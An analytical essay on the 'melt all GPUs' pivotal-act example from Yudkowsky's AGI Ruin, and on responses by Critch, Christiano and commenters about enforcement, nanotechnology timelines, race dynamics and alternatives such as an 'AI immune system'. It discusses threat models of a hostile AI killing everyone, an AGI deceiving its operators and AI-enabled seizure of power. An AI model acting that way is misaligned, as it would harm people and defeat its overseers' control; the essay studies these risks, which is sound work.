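Yudkowsky had a stronger version in mind, in which a team that melted the GPUs and then went to jail would not have performed the act. In the discussion of the first log, he wrote that the act would be pivotal if the nanomachines melted all the GPU farms and also prevented anyone from building a new system "with more than 1 networked GPU". AGI development would then stop "indefinitely pending an unlock". In a 2022 comment he set the limit at four GPUs per cluster. He also said the act had to allow for the reactions of existing political entities, and of interest groups that would try to shut the team down or build new factories and clusters out of its sight.

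Unlike melting everything, a limit on networks would spare phones, game consoles and most laptops. But it's harder to apply, because a network depends on how computers are used, and any two computers on the internet can work on the same problem. One commenter asked what the machines would do about projects like SETI@home, which spread a calculation over many volunteers' home computers. Another expected chip designers to work out which features the machines looked for and then design AI chips without them. The machines could respond by destroying a wider range of chips, but each kind they added would increase the damage to the economy. The reply to the second commenter was that a team with such machines would also be able to make "additional moves". That is probably true, but it means the team would have to keep intervening indefinitely.

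Some commenters thought people would get around the ban by using central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in every computer. One skeptic estimated that GPUs had about a twentyfold advantage for AI. With the cost of a given result halving every 16 months, CPUs would need about five halvings to catch up, or more than half a decade. The skeptic expected catching up to take decades, because much of the past improvement came from GPUs themselves and from the many experiments they made cheap. On that view, a lasting ban would delay AI far longer than melting the chips once.

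Even so, a fixed limit would eventually stop working. If an AGI needed 100,000 GPUs today and software kept improving by a factor of 44 every seven years, it would need about 2,300 GPUs after seven years, about 50 after fourteen, and a single one after about 21. (The starting figure is invented, and a ban would slow software progress.) The limit would have to tighten until it covered individual chips, a situation Yudkowsky expected the great powers to face.

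These requirements amount to worldwide enforcement with no fixed end date. The machines would have to monitor every country and keep up with new chips and algorithms while armies tried to remove them. Somebody would also have to decide when to allow AGI development. One commenter concluded that any genuine pivotal act would turn the team into "an AGI-powered world government".

The commenter in the Iceland exchange also raised a technical objection. A team that could do all this safely could perhaps build a lasting security service against dangerous AI almost as easily, in which case melting GPUs would not be an easier first step. The defender thought it would be far easier, because the first aligned AGIs would probably be only just safe enough for a few limited tasks, and even six months of extra work could turn success into failure. That is a good reason to choose a small task, but a weaker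 reason to choose this one, because the enforcement that makes the act pivotal also makes the task large.

### Thinking time and building time

All of this assumes that the machines exist. The long comment of April 2022 argued that building them would take far longer than people who talk about pivotal acts suppose, because such acts are "constrained by resources and time" and not by intelligence. On the systems the commenter had worked on, finding a solution was probably less than 1 percent of the engineering effort. Almost all the rest went into building the thing, finding out why it failed and rebuilding it.

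No existing factory makes nanomachines, so the AGI would also have to design the equipment that makes them, and people would have to order the parts and assemble it. Before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, the commenter wrote, standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. By April 2022, some took more than 52 weeks. If ten rounds of building and testing each required one wait for parts, the waiting alone would take between two and three years at the earlier delivery times and ten years at the later ones. The figure of ten rounds is hypothetical, and a rich laboratory could overlap them or pay for priority. But even at the earlier delivery times, only about one to eight such rounds would fit in Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years.

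The AGI could not skip these rounds just by reading what other engineers had written. The commenter's example was the F-1, the engine of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Its builders made each one by hand, and each had quirks that nobody wrote down. Even a perfect design would fail at first if a contractor wired some pins wrongly. The project would also cost billions of dollars and employ many people, some of whom would talk, so rivals and governments would probably hear of it. A slow build therefore brings back the danger of seizure, this time before the team has a deterrent.

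The commenter accepted that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, but thought that a hostile AGI would have to go through the same slow start. The delay may still be a bigger problem for a careful team, because the team has to finish before its rivals build AGI, while an unnoticed hostile AI may be able to wait.

When someone asked Yudkowsky in a separate discussion how confident he was that such nanotechnology is physically possible, he replied that "we basically know it's possible". He cited living things, which are full of molecular machines, and the advance design work in the engineer Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*. Weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, whereas Drexler's designs use the much stronger covalent bonds that hold a diamond together. Yudkowsky thought machines made that way would be "to bacteria as airplanes to birds".

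Bacteria are good evidence that tiny machines can copy themselves in the open air. They are weaker evidence that such machines could pick out one kind of chip, which the person who had asked thought could be a separate challenge. Even if the machines are possible, it doesn't follow that anyone could build them in two years. Another commenter accused Yudkowsky of consistently missing the intermediate steps and the large amount of labor, probably by robots, that those steps would require.

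In the February 2022 conversation, Yudkowsky said that designing nanotechnology would take new abstract concepts, which AlphaFold lacks the machinery to invent. He had not explained the previous September why the task was so different from AlphaFold's work on proteins. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to find increasingly clever ways to get more out of narrow systems, for instance by training a second AI to make up for a shortage of simulations. Yudkowsky said this wouldn't work because nobody would have enough data to train the second AI either, with "real tests being expensive, simulation being impossibly expensive". He meant this as a limit on narrow AI, but real tests would be just as expensive for an AGI, so his timetable requires an AGI that can learn far more than people do from the same data.

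Commenters argued over this in a later thread, after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. One of them was running a company trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, and so had every reason to think it possible, but expected it to take years of laboratory work that nobody could do in secret. Simulations that are practical to run leave out some of the weak forces between molecules that matter most in these machines, and researchers who had relied on such simulations found that some of the predicted reactions did not work in the laboratory. Some of the few published experiments are wrong, and an AI that was not allowed to run its own tests would have no sure way to tell which.

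An opponent in the thread asked readers to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, who could run limited simulations but no useful experiments. The opponent gave them perhaps a 40 percent chance of designing working nanotechnology, and expected a superintelligence to be more capable than these scientists and engineers. The entrepreneur compared this to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind his back, which nobody can work out just by thinking. That comparison is too strong, because the scientists would know the laws of physics and a century of chemistry, while the person guessing fingers knows nothing relevant. But the 40 percent was only an intuition, and nobody in the thread had a way to measure how much of the missing knowledge is already implicit in published work.

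The dispute was about machinery that works in an ultra-high vacuum, a much simpler environment than the street outside a data center. An AGI that designed nanomachines without experiments would have to replace years of laboratory work with reasoning, and the more of that work it skipped, the more powerful it would have to be. A weaker, safer AGI would need to run experiments, which might take longer than Yudkowsky's two-year limit.

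## June 2022: the example as a test for alignment proposals

On June 5, 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a post of 43 numbered points on why he expected AGI to kill everyone. He had failed several times to write a well-organized version, so he settled for what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants". The GPU example appears in point 6, where he wrote "burn all GPUs" instead of "melt all GPUs".

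He had used the example with Ngo to convey how powerful a pivotal act must be. In the post he also used it to test alignment proposals, by asking how a proposed method could be used to align a system that could "shut down all the GPUs in the world". He thought many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because either the system clearly can't do anything that powerful or, if it can, it isn't easy to align.

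### Why the system has to be dangerous

The question is only fair if an alignment method really has to work on something that powerful. Yudkowsky's case for this runs through points 4 to 7, 9 and 11, and fits together roughly like this:

1. Two years after the first actor can destroy the world with AGI, five more will be able to (point 4).
2. If the powerful actors all hold back, they only delay this, because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving (point 4).
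3. Building only weak systems doesn't help, because somebody else will build a strong one (point 5).
4. Whoever has AGI first must therefore use it to stop the others (point 6).
5. Stopping them takes a lot of power, and nothing that powerful is safe merely because it is weak (point 7).
6. The builders must therefore run a system that could kill everybody, and must have designed it so that it doesn't (point 9).
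7. They can't train it by letting it fail at the real task, so its good behavior has to carry over from safer training (point 11).

It follows that a method that works only on weak systems won't save anyone.

In point 5, Yudkowsky uses a sponge as his example of something safe, where he had used a rock in his discussion with Ngo. The sponge is "passively safe", meaning that it is harmless without needing any safeguards, but it won't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world. He compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which melts down if its designers' precautions fail. On training, he writes that "you don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs", if only because people would notice.

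Much of the argument depends on the claim that holding back only buys time. Yudkowsky allowed that the time limit would go away if progress in both hardware and software came to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". He evidently thought this was out of reach, and pointed out that people who "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety" ran some of the largest AI projects. That is good evidence that the laboratories wouldn't all stop voluntarily, but much weaker evidence about what governments could make them do.

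*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a later restatement of the case, is more guarded. It says that a pivotal act is the obvious use for an AGI, but only if building an AGI makes sense at all. It also says that performing the act safely would be very difficult and would very likely require substantial breakthroughs in alignment, which is slightly less absolute than the flat denials of 2022.

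### What would count as success

The test is hard, but Yudkowsky's standard for passing it is low. In paragraph −2 of the preamble, he wrote that he would accept an AGI that could carry out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than one billion people. "If there are any survivors," he wrote, "you solved alignment." He did not ask for a proof of alignment or an AI that shares human values exactly.

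Yudkowsky thought nearly all the difficulty was in getting from certain extinction to anything less than certain, and that a team that managed this could probably get the chance below 5 percent with slightly more effort. He called smaller chances of killing fewer people "a nice luxury". The figure of a billion deaths isn't an estimate of how many people burning the GPUs would kill, though it can sound like an offer to trade a billion lives for the world's chips when people quote it beside the GPU example, as they often do.

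As a rule for when to go ahead, the standard only makes sense to somebody as pessimistic as he is. About eight billion people are alive, so near-certain extinction means nearly eight billion expected deaths. In the worst case, where "more than one billion" means everyone, a 49 percent chance of disaster means about 3.9 billion expected deaths, which is a great improvement. But somebody who puts the risk of doing nothing at 10 percent expects 800 million deaths from it, so for that person going ahead is almost five times worse.

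### "A mild overestimate"

Yudkowsky repeated in point 6 that he didn't advocate burning the GPUs. He then called the example "a mild overestimate" of the power and machine cognition a team would need to stop somebody else from destroying the world "in six months or three years".

Readers often describe burning all GPUs as the smallest act that would be enough. Yudkowsky wrote the opposite. If the example weren't an overestimate, he explained, it would be "the minimal pivotal task and hence correct answer", and he could no longer say that he didn't advocate it. His denial therefore depends on there being some smaller act that would also work. (The denial didn't convince everyone: Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, wrote in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the passage could certainly be read as advocacy.)

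Because the example is meant as an overestimate, failing the test is less conclusive than passing it. A method that can align a GPU-burner can presumably align something smaller, but a method that falls a little short might still be good enough for the smaller act. Few methods will fall between the two acts if the overestimate really is mild, but Yudkowsky hasn't named the smaller act, so nobody else can check.

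The gap between the example and the act Yudkowsky had in mind may be wider in alignment difficulty than in required power, because an alignment method could fail on the complications of finding chips outdoors, which the intended act might never involve. The test is therefore more reliable when it rejects a proposal as too weak than when it rejects one as too hard to align.

The phrase also fits only the version of the act in which the machines stop people from building new clusters. A team would have to do more than burn the chips once.

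One commenter suggested a less destructive alternative, a variant of Arbital's uploaded researchers in which thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers would monitor the world's AGI projects and intervene only when something dangerous was about to happen. This would spare nearly all the chips, but it isn't obviously a smaller task for the AI, since somebody would first have to invent the brain scanners and the emulations.

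The test can also have a hopeful result. Another commenter argued that discussing pivotal acts shows which level of intelligence matters in practice. If AIs start to pursue goals in the real world only at a level far above what a pivotal act needs, people mostly don't have to worry about them doing so. Yudkowsky expects AIs to reach the dangerous level first, but the example alone doesn't settle whether he is right.

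### A language model that improves public debate

Yudkowsky's example of a proposal that is too weak was to set GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. (OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023.) He thought the plan would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so a year later.

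He is surely right given that timetable. A more serious version of the proposal would use AI to help people agree on restrictions. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team anonymously rated each of Yudkowsky's points. One rejected point 5 because narrow AI might help humans cooperate. Another thought an AGI would be better used to explain the risks of misalignment or come up with better regulation than to carry out a pivotal act.

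An AI that writes good arguments wouldn't have to persuade Facebook's executives if it helped persuade a government that could close their data centers. It fails the GPU test because it can't destroy GPUs itself, but the plan might still end with the GPUs switched off. The test covers what an AI could do directly to its makers' rivals and leaves out what people might do with its help. Yudkowsky excludes this because he predicts that people won't do enough.

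### A system that can build nanotechnology

An AI that could design the chip-burning machines would be strong enough for a pivotal act. But nanotechnology is also Yudkowsky's standard example of how a hostile AI would kill everyone, so the operators would be authorizing the AI to work on a technology it could use to kill them. In point 3, he gives an AI with that ability and authorization as his first example of a system that people must align on the first try.

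Developers usually correct an AI by looking at what it does and penalizing bad results. Yudkowsky argues in point 10 that this can't work here, because the bad results may kill or deceive the people who would penalize them. In point 30 he argues more generally that developers couldn't rely on checking the AI's plans first either, because an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be "much weaker than humans in that domain" and so can't do anything that people couldn't already do.

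Some of the DeepMind researchers disagreed. One asked why developers should rely on good behavior carrying over to the dangerous setting when they could train for it there. That answers the problem only if someone can catch a lethal output before it takes effect. Another rejected point 30, arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A third thought "debate", in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, might be enough when combined with tools for seeing what goes on inside an AI.

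How much easier it is to check a solution than to find one depends on the subject. A person who could never have solved a hard sudoku can check the solution in a minute. But to check a design for self-copying machines, people need to know that the machines will do their job outdoors and that they won't do anything else, and there is no short test for the second part. The objection is therefore much more convincing in mathematics than it is for these machines.

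### An AI that only proves theorems

In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence as soon as humanity gave them a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. He thought this scenario would offer a plausible way to save the world. Developers could try to build a shallow AI that found the proof by memorizing a vast number of patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as well as people do.

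There are no such aliens, so the AI needs some other use. Yudkowsky didn't know of one, but he told Ngo that a pivotal use would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research, even though he still wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody.

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue about how someone might arrive at the locked-up theorem checker described on the page on pivotal acts. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and each time Bob finds a danger, she restricts it further. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon, then keeps it from learning about humans, then allows it only a few bits of output. In the end, the AI may only write proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. A separate program checks each proof and reports yes or no, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might be safe but says the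 AI is now useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and Bob asks how that would save the world.

AI has since answered Alice's question. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI's models resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and the Navier–Stokes problem, a much more prestigious problem about fluid flow, in September. On October 6 OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on open problems. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, at first ranked this as arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

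The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Nobody had to trust Claude or even understand the argument, which is what made theorem-proving attractive to Yudkowsky.

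Unlike Alice's sealed box, Claude also writes software and runs on people's own computers. Its success shows that AI can find such proofs, but not that anyone could build an equally good prover that only finds proofs.

No one seems to have found the use that Bob asked for, either. Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing it to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of enriched uranium, not yet weapons grade. He thought the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Williams thought the skill might not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, and that AIs might solve the hardest problems there while struggling to plan a wedding.

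Snider (2026) came closest to a proposal in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*. He argued that an AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might be able to do the same with the billions of features inside a neural network, and so automate research on AI safety. He also thought it lucky that superhuman research had arrived before AIs that act widely in the world on their own. He may be right, but this work wouldn't be theorem-proving. Lean can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had already agreed on an exact statement of it, but there is no agreed formal statement of "this AI is safe". A commenter doubted that there was any robust kind of alignment for such an AI to find.

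Proofs do help with some of the theory. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, described a startup called Resolution whose AI agents spent about a week, and an estimated $135,000, turning a major result in geometry into some 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution wants to use it to study how AIs generalize from their training. Bob had guessed that a magic proof box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead but MIRI's field only "a week or a month", because MIRI's work was mostly thinking up theorems. That guess may now look too low, but thinking up theorems is still a bottleneck. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimated that AI made them about 50 percent more productive at mathematics. The gain was limited because the work also includes coming up with theorems and making the results clear, and AI was still pretty bad at some of it.

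Perhaps nobody has found a pivotal theorem because a pivotal act has to change what rival AI builders do, and a proof only changes what people know. Even a perfect proof that some design is lethal would stop only the builders who cared about it, unless somebody made the others stop.

### Is there really no weak pivotal act?

Yudkowsky wrote at the end of point 7, "There are no pivotal weak acts." He meant that if people can't already prevent every other AGI from destroying the world, an AI weak enough to be passively safe can't do it either.

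His best argument is that the other AGI builders don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would like to stop them. An AI that adds only a little to what people can do is therefore unlikely to overcome them, especially if they have a similar AI. One commenter found the claim more believable after thinking of a pivotal act as something that has to disrupt other laboratories' plans. An AI that can disrupt rivals' plans can probably disrupt its owners' plans too.

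Yudkowsky also wrote that there is "no reason" why a weak pivotal act should exist, and that people had looked for one without success. A failed search is some evidence that none exists, and the more thorough the search, the stronger the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially gives such an act a 50 percent chance of existing. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding an act that exists, its failure should lower the probability that one exists to about 9 percent. If the search had only a 50 percent chance of finding it, the probability should fall to about 33 percent. The searchers were a fairly small group, and Yudkowsky discounted plans that relied on political cooperation, so the search was probably least thorough for those plans.

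The argument also assumes that an AI powerful enough to stop everyone would have other dangerous abilities. A chess program is far better than any human at chess but isn't dangerous. An AI might similarly be superhuman at one pivotal kind of engineering and no better than people at anything dangerous. Yudkowsky tries to rule this out in point 8 by repeating his argument about red and blue cars. One commenter still hoped for an AI that was superhuman only at nanotechnology, while another expected any AI that could design working nanotechnology to be far better than people at hacking too. If Yudkowsky is wrong about how abilities generalize, his claim that there are no weak pivotal acts loses much of its support.

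The DeepMind researchers were divided on points 4, 5, 7 and 9, and they disagreed most with point 6. They thought somebody had to end the period of acute risk, but not that a few actors had to do it in one unilateral act. Several accepted point 7 only with conditions, for instance if a pivotal act means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action". One rejected it outright because there might be engineering solutions without a powerful general agent, or solutions that need no AI at all. Eight people from one company are a small sample, and some rated one-sentence summaries instead of the original text. But their list of the questions behind the disagreement includes an assumption of the GPU test, that global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work.

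## 2022: the case against planning such an act

Andrew Critch had attacked this assumption about cooperation about seven weeks before *AGI Ruin* came out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he wrote that dozens of people had given him the same argument for letting one AI laboratory shut down all the others by force. They came from the effective altruism and rationality communities, two overlapping groups that take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Some were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen meant it. The argument goes roughly like this:

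1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but lets other projects carry on, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everybody.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to build weapons against other groups' hardware, such as nanotechnology that targets GPUs.

Critch agreed that AGI is that dangerous and that later projects could be fatal, but he wanted to blame "the world", rather than the first group as in the argument, for letting those projects continue. He did not agree that the first group should attack anyone's hardware.

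Critch's main reason for opposing such a plan was that a company with AGI doesn't have to stop the others by itself. On the way to AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch expected technology companies to supply advice and some of the infrastructure rather than leave the whole job to governments, but he denied that one laboratory had to do all the work and make all the judgment calls.

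### Fallacy or forecast?

Critch called the argument fallacious. As he wrote it, he was right, because the conclusion only follows with the extra premise that nobody else will stop the other projects in time. But most of the people he was criticizing believed that premise, as Yudkowsky did.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made this point in reply to *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. People who talk about pivotal acts picture a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organizations don't. It does them no good to hear that this is the United Nations' job if they can't get the United Nations to care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote. On this view they are simply pessimistic about institutions, which may be a mistake but isn't a fallacy. (The same reader agreed with Critch about the harm of advocating aggressive unilateral action.)

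Another reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no special technology. Any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch liked this account, which describes the disagreement better than the word "fallacy" does. Yudkowsky expected so little from politics that he thought a plan would have to rely almost entirely on technology.

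The pessimists' favorite evidence was gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more infectious or more deadly in order to study it. One commenter pointed out that the world had plenty of ideas for regulating this work and plenty of frightening demonstrations of what it could do, but still had not banned it. Banning it should also be easier than banning dangerous AI, because everybody knows what a plague is and nobody stands to make a fortune from enhanced viruses. The commenter asked how a demonstration of AI's abilities would lead governments to ban dangerous AI when they had failed to ban gain-of-function research.

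Yudkowsky challenged Critch over the same example. Critch had written that humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as if an AGI had escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. Yudkowsky thought this was obviously impossible in real life. He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, because that should be vastly simpler, and promised to change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch managed the harder task. Critch replied that "from outside the universe" he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but that giving up on mainstream institutions wasn't productive. He was therefore fairly pessimistic too, and disagreed with Yudkowsky more about what to do.

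The comparison with viruses is good evidence that a scary demonstration isn't enough, but weaker evidence that no demonstration would be. Another commenter noted that gain-of-function research threatens individual people much more than governments, and that a government might respond differently to an AI that could plausibly overthrow it. About a year later, the commenter who first raised the example wrote that he should probably lose some credit for it, because the world had moved at least marginally closer to governments stopping AI work, though he still did not expect a ban.

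He had also made the much stronger claim that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude" compared with aiming for a joint one, even after allowing for everyone's hostile reaction. That can only be true if cooperation is close to hopeless. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred, so even if the unilateral act were certain to work, governments could have at most a 1 percent chance of succeeding together. If the act had a 5 percent chance, they could have at most a 0.05 percent chance. One failed attempt to regulate virologists is far too little evidence for that much confidence.

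### What the intention does by itself

Critch thought that planning a pivotal act would do damage even if no one ever carried it out. A laboratory with such a plan would have to hire people willing to take, or at least tolerate, a very hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. He expected them to distrust neighboring institutions, which would then not want to work with them. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well and start to suspect each other of disloyalty. If they obtained a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. In his June follow-up, he added that a chief executive would have good reason to be nervous about employing such people, since one of them might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it for his own idea of the greater good.

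A commenter asked whether there was any reason to think that teams would be biased when they weighed the risk of acting against the risk of waiting. There is one even if each team is honest and careful. Suppose five teams each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is safe enough to use. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, and it only takes one. (The numbers are invented, and the teams' errors might not be independent.)

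Critch also expected other companies to find out about the plan, because people change jobs and talk. Those companies would learn that a competitor was prepared to invade their property, and might fear for their own safety if the operation went wrong. They would also see that whoever got AGI first would decide how everyone else was allowed to work on safety. Both concerns would make them race harder to get it first.

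He gave no model of this, but a small game with made-up numbers shows how it could happen. Two developers can each race to build AGI or hold back. Each values winning at 1, a catastrophe at −1, and a safe win by the rival at *u*. Suppose the rival is racing. If a developer holds back, there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and an 80 percent chance that the rival wins safely, which is worth −0.2 + 0.8*u* on average. If it races too, the hurry raises the chance of catastrophe to 30 percent, and each developer has a 35 percent chance of winning, which is worth −0.3 + 0.35(1 + *u*) on average.

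| Value of a rival's safe win (*u*) | Holding back | Racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.33 | Hold back |
| 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.25 | About equal |
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.05 | Race |
| −0.5 | −0.60 | −0.13 | Race |

A developer that expects to live comfortably in a world where its rival won can let the rival go ahead slowly. If it expects the rival to melt its hardware and then decide what anyone may build, *u* falls, and below about 0.56 the developer does better by racing, although this raises the risk of catastrophe by half. The outcome is worse still in the last row, where both developers would get 0 if neither raced. Each would get 0.6 by racing alone, so both race and end up with negative payoffs.

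One commenter didn't think pivotal-act plans made much difference here, because companies already had more than enough reasons to race. In the game, this means *u* is already low. If *u* is 0.3, the developer races anyway. Lowering *u* to 0 doesn't change that choice, but it raises the maximum risk the developer will accept when both race from about 37 percent to about 47 percent.

Another commenter argued that people who care about the future should be about equally happy to see any other such person succeed, so they would have no need to race each other. This is the case where *u* is near 1, and holding back is then the better choice in the game. But *u* depends on what the rival believes about the team with the plan, and a team like Yudkowsky's, which has an act in mind but won't say what it is, gives its rivals very little information to judge it by.

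The forum post *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* uses a similar game to point to a different danger. Its author had software do the algebra and did not check the results carefully. In the first version, whoever builds a safe AGI immediately controls all other AI development. The world then runs the risk of disaster only once, however many developers race, so joining a race that has already begun adds no danger and always benefits the developer who joins. In the second version, the winner can't stop the loser, and the world runs the risk twice if both race, which gives each developer a reason to stay out. A believable plan for a pivotal act moves the developers from the second situation to the first, even if nobody finds the plan frightening.

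None of this is evidence about real companies. According to Critch, the successful laboratories of the time did not pursue pivotal acts, so nobody could observe how their competitors would have reacted. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and people who assess only the act itself overlook it.

### An "immune system" instead of an act

Critch did not object to humanity owning tools that destroy hardware. He thought it much nicer to shut down a runaway AI with something that affects only electronics, such as a non-nuclear device that emits an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), than with explosives or brainwashing. But he opposed AGI laboratories planning to build such tools. They would be invading other people's property, which he considered frightening enough, with the help of an AGI that might be deceiving them.

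He developed this argument in June in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He accepted that humanity needed to change course substantially, and agreed with Yudkowsky that anything able to stop every other AGI would be too powerful to be safe through weakness alone. He took this as a reason against any single actor trying to stop them. A "pivotal process" would reach the same outcome through many institutions, each responsible for part of it.

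Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of EMP emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in different jurisdictions. Critch didn't claim that the process would succeed, but he thought it would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because it wouldn't keep raising alarm about a secret plan to change everything at once.

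Yudkowsky answered by asking who would run the "world global dictatorship" in charge of the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. "I said 'burn all GPUs' to be frank about these things being scary," he wrote. He had not stressed this purpose of the example in 2021. In his view, Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vaguer, and nobody could tell whether it was less scary until Critch filled in the details.

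Critch asked readers to set aside whether the immune system would work, since he was writing about how an outcome comes about. Demanding a full design is therefore a little unfair. But his example involves destroying people's equipment, and it is reasonable to ask whether spreading the work among many institutions makes that any less coercive.

Within one country, it probably does. A government that passes a law, installs emitters on its own territory and answers to its own courts still coerces people, but in the way it does when it makes a factory owner close an unsafe plant. People can object before the emitters are installed, and a later government can remove them, whereas nobody would get a vote on Yudkowsky's nanomachines.

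The difficulty is that a country may refuse to join the network. Its neighbors could then either leave a gap big enough for an AGI project or force the country to join, which is much of what Critch wanted to avoid. One commenter thought an EMP emitter would in practice be something like a missile with a small warhead, and asked what it would do if it were in the United States and the rogue AI appeared to be in China or Russia.

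Mistakes would be a problem even among willing countries. If the network checked a million computer installations once a day, and wrongly flagged only one check in ten million, it would attack an innocent installation about every ten days. (These figures are invented, and human review could lower the error rate, at the cost of giving a real rogue AI more time.)

Critch's version is a large improvement because it removes the secrecy and most of the unilateral action, but it still involves a good deal of force. One reader suggested that neither Critch nor Yudkowsky could currently name a strategy that would change humanity's course without doing something far outside acceptable politics, and nobody in the discussion named one.

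A defender of pivotal acts raised another difficulty in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A "safer" plan can mean one that is less likely to *cause* a disaster or one that is less likely to be *followed* by a disaster. When American regulators blocked some Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the resulting shortage did much more harm. Similarly, a careful laboratory that refuses to act alone avoids destroying the world itself, but a careless one may destroy it six months later. The defender supported slowing the whole field down, but thought it seemed suicidal to slow only the most careful project just when it had an AGI to deploy.

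That is a fair warning, but it depends on the careful project having an aligned AGI and knowing it. If the project may be wrong about that, as the five teams in the earlier example may be, the extra steps also give it a chance to catch the error.

### Power enough to rule

Paul Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky on Arbital about genies, responded to *AGI Ruin* later in June 2022 with a numbered list called *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. His fifth and sixth disagreements concern pivotal acts.

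In the sixth, he noted that in many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains overwhelming power over everyone else, then uses it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. But a laboratory that could force a chip restriction on every state could force anything else on them too. States would correctly see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence.

Yudkowsky had more or less granted the premise the year before, when he suggested that the team could deter governments by being able to melt other things. A machine that could melt only GPUs would be less threatening, but it couldn't fend off an army. The promise to stop at GPUs therefore depends on the operators' character. Other countries couldn't enforce it, and the operators might break it after ten years of being able to do as they liked.

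A coalition of governments that enforced a chip ban would also have enormous power, but its members already have armies and watch each other, and any of them could leave. If the members agreed on something awful, these checks would protect people less than they might seem to, but people would still have more protection than they would against a single team.

Christiano also thought that anyone who prefers this route to ordinary political influence must be extremely confident about the details of politics. He granted that a successful policy of restricting AI would be historically unusual, but he gave it a much better chance than Yudkowsky gave human survival. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it would be to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would react, and how poisonous it is to have such a plan at all. By 2026 Christiano was calling for a pause himself,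 so he was not objecting to restrictions on AI as such.

### Many contributions instead of one act

In his fifth and more fundamental disagreement, he rejects the idea that anyone needs a pivotal act. Aligned AI systems could reduce the danger from unaligned ones in several ways at once. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he called "free energy". By this he meant the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively, such as profitable work nobody has done yet or security holes nobody has closed. No single contribution has to be decisive. He thought that looking for a decisive one led people to tell unrealistic stories about the future and misled them about what AI laboratories should do.

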